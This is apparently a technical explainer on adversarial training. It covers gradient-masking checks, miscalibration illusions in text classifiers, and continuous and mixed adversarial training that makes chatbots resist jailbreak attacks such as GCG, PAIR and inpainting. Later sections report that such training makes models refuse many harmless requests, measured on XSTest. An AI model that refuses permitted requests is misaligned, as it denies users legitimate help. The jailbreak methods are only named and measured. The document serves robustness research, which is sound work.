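| 1. Before training | Finite differences on a few images | The gradient and the measured slope disagree | A programming error or a component without a usable derivative |
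| 2. Every epoch | Zero gradients; accuracy on attacked and clean images | Many zeros, or higher accuracy on attacked images | Saturated probabilities; label leaking or an attack that corrects mistakes |
| 3. Every epoch | FGSM and PGD-10 on validation images | PGD-10 accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best while FGSM accuracy holds or rises | Catastrophic overfitting; return to an earlier checkpoint |
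| 4. Every few epochs | Short Square Attack | Accuracy at least 8 points lower than under PGD-10 | Masking that PGD-10 can't detect |
| 5. Finished model | PGD with 100 or more steps, restarts and two losses | Accuracy still falling, or a large gap between the losses | Too short an attack; saturation or cancelling gradients |
| 6. Finished model | Growing budgets, starting from the original image | Accuracy rises with the budget or never reaches zero | A failing attack, which needs repair before any result counts |
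| 7. Finished model | AutoAttack, then a guided or adaptive attack | A much lower accuracy than in step 5 | Masking that the earlier tests missed; report the lowest figure |

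## Adversarial training of text classifiers and language models

The tests above were designed for images, whose pixel values an attacker can change by small amounts. Text doesn't allow this. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token $v$ into a list of numbers called its embedding, $E(v)$. The model is differentiable with respect to the embeddings, but someone typing text can only swap one token for another. For a replacement $v'$, the gradient predicts a loss of

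$$L(v') \approx L(v) + \big(E(v')-E(v)\big)\cdot\nabla_{E(v)} L.$$

FGSM relies on the same kind of linear approximation, but an attacker working on an image can take shorter steps when the approximation is poor. With text, the distance between the embeddings of the original token and its replacement fixes the step length. The attacker can therefore use the gradient only to pick promising replacements, and must run the model on each one to measure its actual effect. Trying every combination is impossible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ sequences of twenty tokens.

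### Overconfident text classifiers

Many attacks on text classifiers replace words or letters and measure how the predicted probability changes. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues found that such attacks often fail when the model's confidence is extremely high or extremely low. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to classify film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes data set as positive or negative. They then divided its logits by a constant called the temperature, which moves the model's confidence towards 100% when it is low and towards 50% when it is high. As with the image classifiers, the same adversarial examples still fool the model after rescaling.

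An attacker can undo the effect by choosing a new temperature, attacking the rescaled copy and trying the resulting reviews on the unmodified model. The simplest choice is the temperature at which the model's probabilities best fit a set of labelled reviews. The table shows accuracy (%) under two word-replacement attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, before and after this recalibration:

| Model | Confidence on attacked reviews | TextFooler, before / after | PWWS, before / after |
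| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 86.0 | 17.8 / – | 20.4 / – |
| Same model, low temperature | 99.95 | 54.4 / 17.8 | 59.3 / 20.5 |
| Same model, high temperature | 50.00 | 21.0 / 21.9 | 25.2 / 27.6 |
| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 99.9 | 47.2 / 18.8 | 53.0 / 21.4 |
| PGD on embeddings | 87.3 | 19.9 / – | 26.7 / – |
| PGD on embeddings, normalised gradients | 99.9 | 58.0 / 17.7 | 64.5 / 25.2 |
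| Danskin's Descent Direction | 99.9 | 56.5 / 18.4 | 61.1 / 23.1 |

At the low temperature, accuracy under PWWS appeared almost three times as high, but recalibration removed the whole gain. Recalibration did not help the attack against the underconfident model, but searching directly for the temperature at which the attack worked best lowered that model's accuracy under PWWS to 20.9%.

Raina and colleagues explain that the signal the attack receives is too noisy. Rounding probably causes much of this noise, as in the saturated image models. The underconfident model's average confidence was 50.00007% on the original reviews and 50.00004% on the attacked ones. That difference is only about five times the smallest difference that 32-bit numbers can represent at this size.

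The last rows are more worrying because the change in the model's confidence was unintended. Danskin's Descent Direction rescales the gradient to length 1 at every parameter update. Without that step, the trained model's confidence on attacked reviews was 86.2%. Adding the step to ordinary training, with no adversarial examples, raised apparent accuracy under PWWS from 20.4% to 53.0%. A likely reason is that normalisation gives a batch the model already fits well as much influence as one it gets wrong, so training keeps widening the gaps between logits.

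Training with seven attack steps instead of three reduced the illusion, as apparent robustness fell and real robustness rose. With seven steps, Danskin's Descent Direction had 40.1% accuracy under PWWS before recalibration and 31.2% after it, although results varied widely between runs.

The effect also occurred with other models and data. Lowering the temperature raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 21.2% to 58.7% for RoBERTa and from 21.2% to 53.3% for BERT. For DeBERTa, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 88.2% on AGNews, which has four news topics, and from 11.8% to 28.9% on Twitter posts labelled with six emotions. The true accuracies can be no higher than the first figure in each pair.

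Transferred examples revealed only part of the problem. The Danskin model's accuracy was 50.0% on reviews that PWWS had altered to fool the ordinary model, far above the 23.1% after recalibration.

Raina and colleagues also used a high temperature during training, which forces the model to separate its logits more widely. Training at a temperature of 200 gave 31.5% accuracy under PWWS after recalibration, compared with 21.4% at the usual temperature. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point. The gain looks real, but they measured it with ordinary recalibration, and a direct search for the worst temperature might reduce it.

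### Two substitutes for a harmful reply

The developer of a chatbot wants it to refuse harmful requests however the user phrases them. The counterpart of the 0-1 loss here is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. Computing this loss requires the model to write a reply and a person or another model to judge it, so the attack has no direct gradient to follow. Attacks used in training therefore usually make two substitutions.

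The first approach perturbs vectors instead of text. Continuous adversarial training adds a small perturbation to each token's embedding, and latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations inside the network. Both can use PGD. However, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) point out in *MixAT* that most perturbed embeddings do not correspond to any text. Training may therefore teach the model to resist inputs that nobody can type, while a rephrased request lies outside the perturbation budget.

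*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) used perturbation budgets ranging from 5% to 30% of the average embedding length. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are 141% of that length apart, so a perturbation within these budgets normally can't reach another token's embedding. A model that resists every such perturbation is therefore not guaranteed to resist even one changed word.

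The other substitution replaces harmfulness with the likelihood of one fixed harmful reply. Suppose a model answers a request harmfully every time but spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 wordings. Each wording has a likelihood of only 0.1%, so the model will appear safe under an objective that measures only one of them. A model can also learn to avoid the fixed reply's opening words and still give the same information in another form.

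### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues call their method CAT. Its training data pair each harmful request $x$ with a harmful reply $h$ and a safe reply $s$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The attack takes ten signed gradient steps to find a perturbation $\delta$ that raises $\log p(h\mid x+\delta)$. The program then updates the model to minimise

$$-\tfrac12\log p(s\mid x+\delta)+\tfrac12\log p(h\mid x+\delta)-\log p(a\mid u),$$

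where $u$ is an ordinary request and $a$ its answer. The three terms are the toward loss, which makes the refusal more likely, the away loss, which makes the harmful reply less likely, and the utility loss, which preserves normal behaviour.

The toward loss also constrains many of the replies that the fixed harmful reply $h$ leaves out. If the refusal has a probability of 90%, all other replies together have at most 10%, whatever their wording. But this limit holds only at the perturbation the attack found, which was chosen to make $h$ likely. A different perturbation might make the refusal unlikely without making $h$ more likely. Xhonneux and colleagues leave attacks on the safe reply to future work. Danskin's theorem does not justify this part of the update either, because the attack and the toward loss use different objectives.

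The away loss must be limited because its logarithm has no lower bound. Reducing the harmful reply's probability from 100% to 0.7% lowers this loss by about as much as reducing it from 0.7% to 0.005%, although the second reduction hardly affects safety. For a single token with logit $z$ and probability $p$, the slope of $\log p$ with respect to $z$ is $1-p$, which stays close to 1 as $p$ approaches zero. In early experiments, the away loss dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests.

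Xhonneux and colleagues therefore reduce the slope of the away loss to a thousandth of its value once the loss falls below −5, and do the same for the toward loss below 0.5. (The formula in their main text has the inequality reversed, but their appendix and settings match this description.) They also tried $-\log(1-p)$, the away loss proposed by Mazeika and colleagues. Its slope is $p$, which shrinks on its own as the harmful reply becomes unlikely. But they could not find settings for this loss that made a model both robust and useful.

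A second method, CAPO, divides the model's odds of the safe reply over the harmful one under attack by the original model's odds on the unperturbed request. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithm of this ratio and a target. In the usual setting the target is 2, so the odds should become about 7.4 times as high, and the loss penalizes overshooting as much as falling short. CAPO uses neither caps nor a utility loss.

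Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, found that removing the caps from CAT improved robustness. They also replaced the utility loss with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model's outputs on ordinary requests. Training evidently needs some constraint on the model, but it need not be a cap on the away loss.

### Robustness to text and refusals of harmless requests

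The main advantage of continuous attacks is speed. R2D2, an earlier method by Mazeika and colleagues, trains on token sequences found by the greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) attack. It needs 2,570 passes through the network for each adversarial example, while CAT needs 20. Xhonneux and colleagues report that over the whole of training, CAT takes about 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, and CAPO about 300 times fewer.

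The protection partly extends to text attacks. On Mistral-7B, CAT lowered GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5%. Against PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, it lowered the rate only from 90% to 77.5%. These percentages come from 40 harmful requests, so one request changes them by 2.5 points. Fine-tuning Gemma with CAPO's loss but without perturbations lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, so the perturbations contribute to the protection.

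Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a theoretical explanation. For simplified transformers that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt, they prove a bound on the error under attack that falls as the embedding budget used in training grows. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. If the largest singular value is $\sigma$, an embedding budget of $\epsilon$ covers every input change up to $\epsilon/\sigma$. But the inputs in this theory are lists of real numbers, so it does not model changes from one token to another. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites related work by Fu and colleagues in which training on short adversarial suffixes protected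 against much longer ones.

Adversarially trained models also refuse harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests as commands, in the style of the harmful training data. R2D2's model answered 42.5% of them. Mistral-7B still answered all of them after CAT, but the smaller Phi-3-Mini went from answering 97.5% to 65%. With CAPO, Phi-3-Mini answered 90%. Evaluations miss these refusals when they omit the normal chat format. When Xhonneux and colleagues used that format for 5,700 multiple-choice questions, the original Zephyr-7B refused none, their trained version refused 217 and R2D2's refused 308.

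Testing on their set of 40 requests underestimates excessive refusals. Dékány and colleagues found that the released CAT version of Zephyr-7B answered 97.5% of those requests but only 50.8% of the 250 in XSTest, a benchmark designed to detect such refusals. The original model answered 98.8% of the XSTest requests.

### Combining vectors with text

Dékány and colleagues' method, MixAT, applies the embedding attack to both original and paraphrased harmful requests. A variant also includes some GCG examples. The table gives their results for Llama3-8B, in percent. "Any attack" is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack in their test set succeeded.

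| Training | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | XSTest requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.5 | 67.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| CAT | 7.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| LAT, released model | 0.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 63.6 |
| Paraphrases only | 52.5 | 22.5 | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| MixAT | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 47.6 |

CAT protects against GCG but not PAIR, and training on paraphrases does the reverse. MixAT protects against both, but the trained model refuses more than half of the harmless requests. LAT looks like a good compromise, but when Dékány and colleagues repeated its training with the public code, at least one attack succeeded in 67.5% of cases instead of 40%.

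The training attack also has to be updated as the model changes. Generating all the MixAT examples on the original model beforehand raised the share of requests that at least one attack could break from 25% to 52.5%. Training Llama3-8B with MixAT takes about five hours on three GPUs, less than with CAT. Adding GCG examples makes training take almost eight times as long on the same hardware.

Hu and colleagues instead looked for more varied training requests. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to generate prompts that fit a given harmful reply. Their method, DAT, then applies the CAT attack to the embeddings of these prompts. They tested Llama3-8B on 100 harmful requests, with these results in percent:

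| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 9 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Generated prompts, no embedding attack | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

Best-of-N tries many random variations of a request, and inpainting generates new prompts with a diffusion model. MixAT with GCG fails on 77% of requests here, almost entirely because of inpainting, whereas Dékány and colleagues had broken it on only 15%. The XSTest scores can be compared only within each table, because even the untrained model scores very differently in the two.

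DAT has by far the lowest worst-case rate, and on the larger Qwen2.5-14B its rate was 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT with GCG. But DAT trains on prompts generated by the same method as the inpainting attack's, so its low inpainting rate is evidence that training on such prompts works, but not that DAT resists unfamiliar attacks.

All of these methods except training on paraphrases alone search for perturbations that make a fixed reply more likely, and DAT also builds its prompts around fixed replies. Hu and colleagues mention an alternative attack objective that Geisler and colleagues proposed in 2025, the expected harmfulness of the model's own replies. In the example with 1,000 wordings, this objective correctly gives the maximum value. But its gradient has to be estimated from sampled replies, and if these are all refusals with a harmfulness of zero, a simple estimate is zero too.

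### Masking or failure to generalise

The results for text classifiers directly measure masking, because only the temperature changes between runs and the new examples fool the unmodified model. The tables for language models do not provide this kind of evidence, since each attack searches a different set of prompts.

Square Attack can expose gradient masking in an image classifier because it uses no gradients and searches the same box around the image as PGD. Inpainting also uses no gradients from the target, and it beats GCG on the CAT model by 88% to 4%. But GCG keeps the original request and adds a string of tokens, whereas inpainting writes a different prompt, so this gap could arise even if CAT's gradients were perfectly informative about added strings.

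Hu and colleagues similarly distinguish between failing to find the worst perturbation near a training prompt and training on too narrow a range of prompts. Their results support this distinction. Training on generated prompts alone reduced the success rate of inpainting attacks to 23% but left Best-of-N at 88%, while adding an embedding attack reduced Best-of-N to zero. The high inpainting rates of the earlier methods are therefore most plausibly a failure to generalise. This doesn't rule out gradient masking as well, since a weak search near each prompt could go unnoticed.

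Xhonneux and colleagues checked for masking. When they removed the embedding attack's budget, its loss fell to nearly zero on every model, but some image classifiers with masked gradients pass the same check. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.99 between the losses that continuous attacks and GCG reach, but its p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points. Both attacks follow the model's gradients towards the same fixed reply, so masking could weaken both and leave the correlation intact.

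The model's confidence is less likely to mask gradients here than in the text classifiers, because the attack raises the log-likelihood of a chosen reply. As with Lee and Chandrakasan's targeted loss, this objective does not flatten when the model is confident. A sharply curved loss could still give the attack misleading gradients.

A more informative test would compare searches with and without gradients over the same set of added strings, using the same fixed target reply and number of model runs. The first model tested should be one trained with Xhonneux and colleagues' one-step version of CAPO, because image models most often learn to mask gradients during one-step training. On Gemma, the one-step version lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version, but GCG was the only attack they ran on the one-step model.
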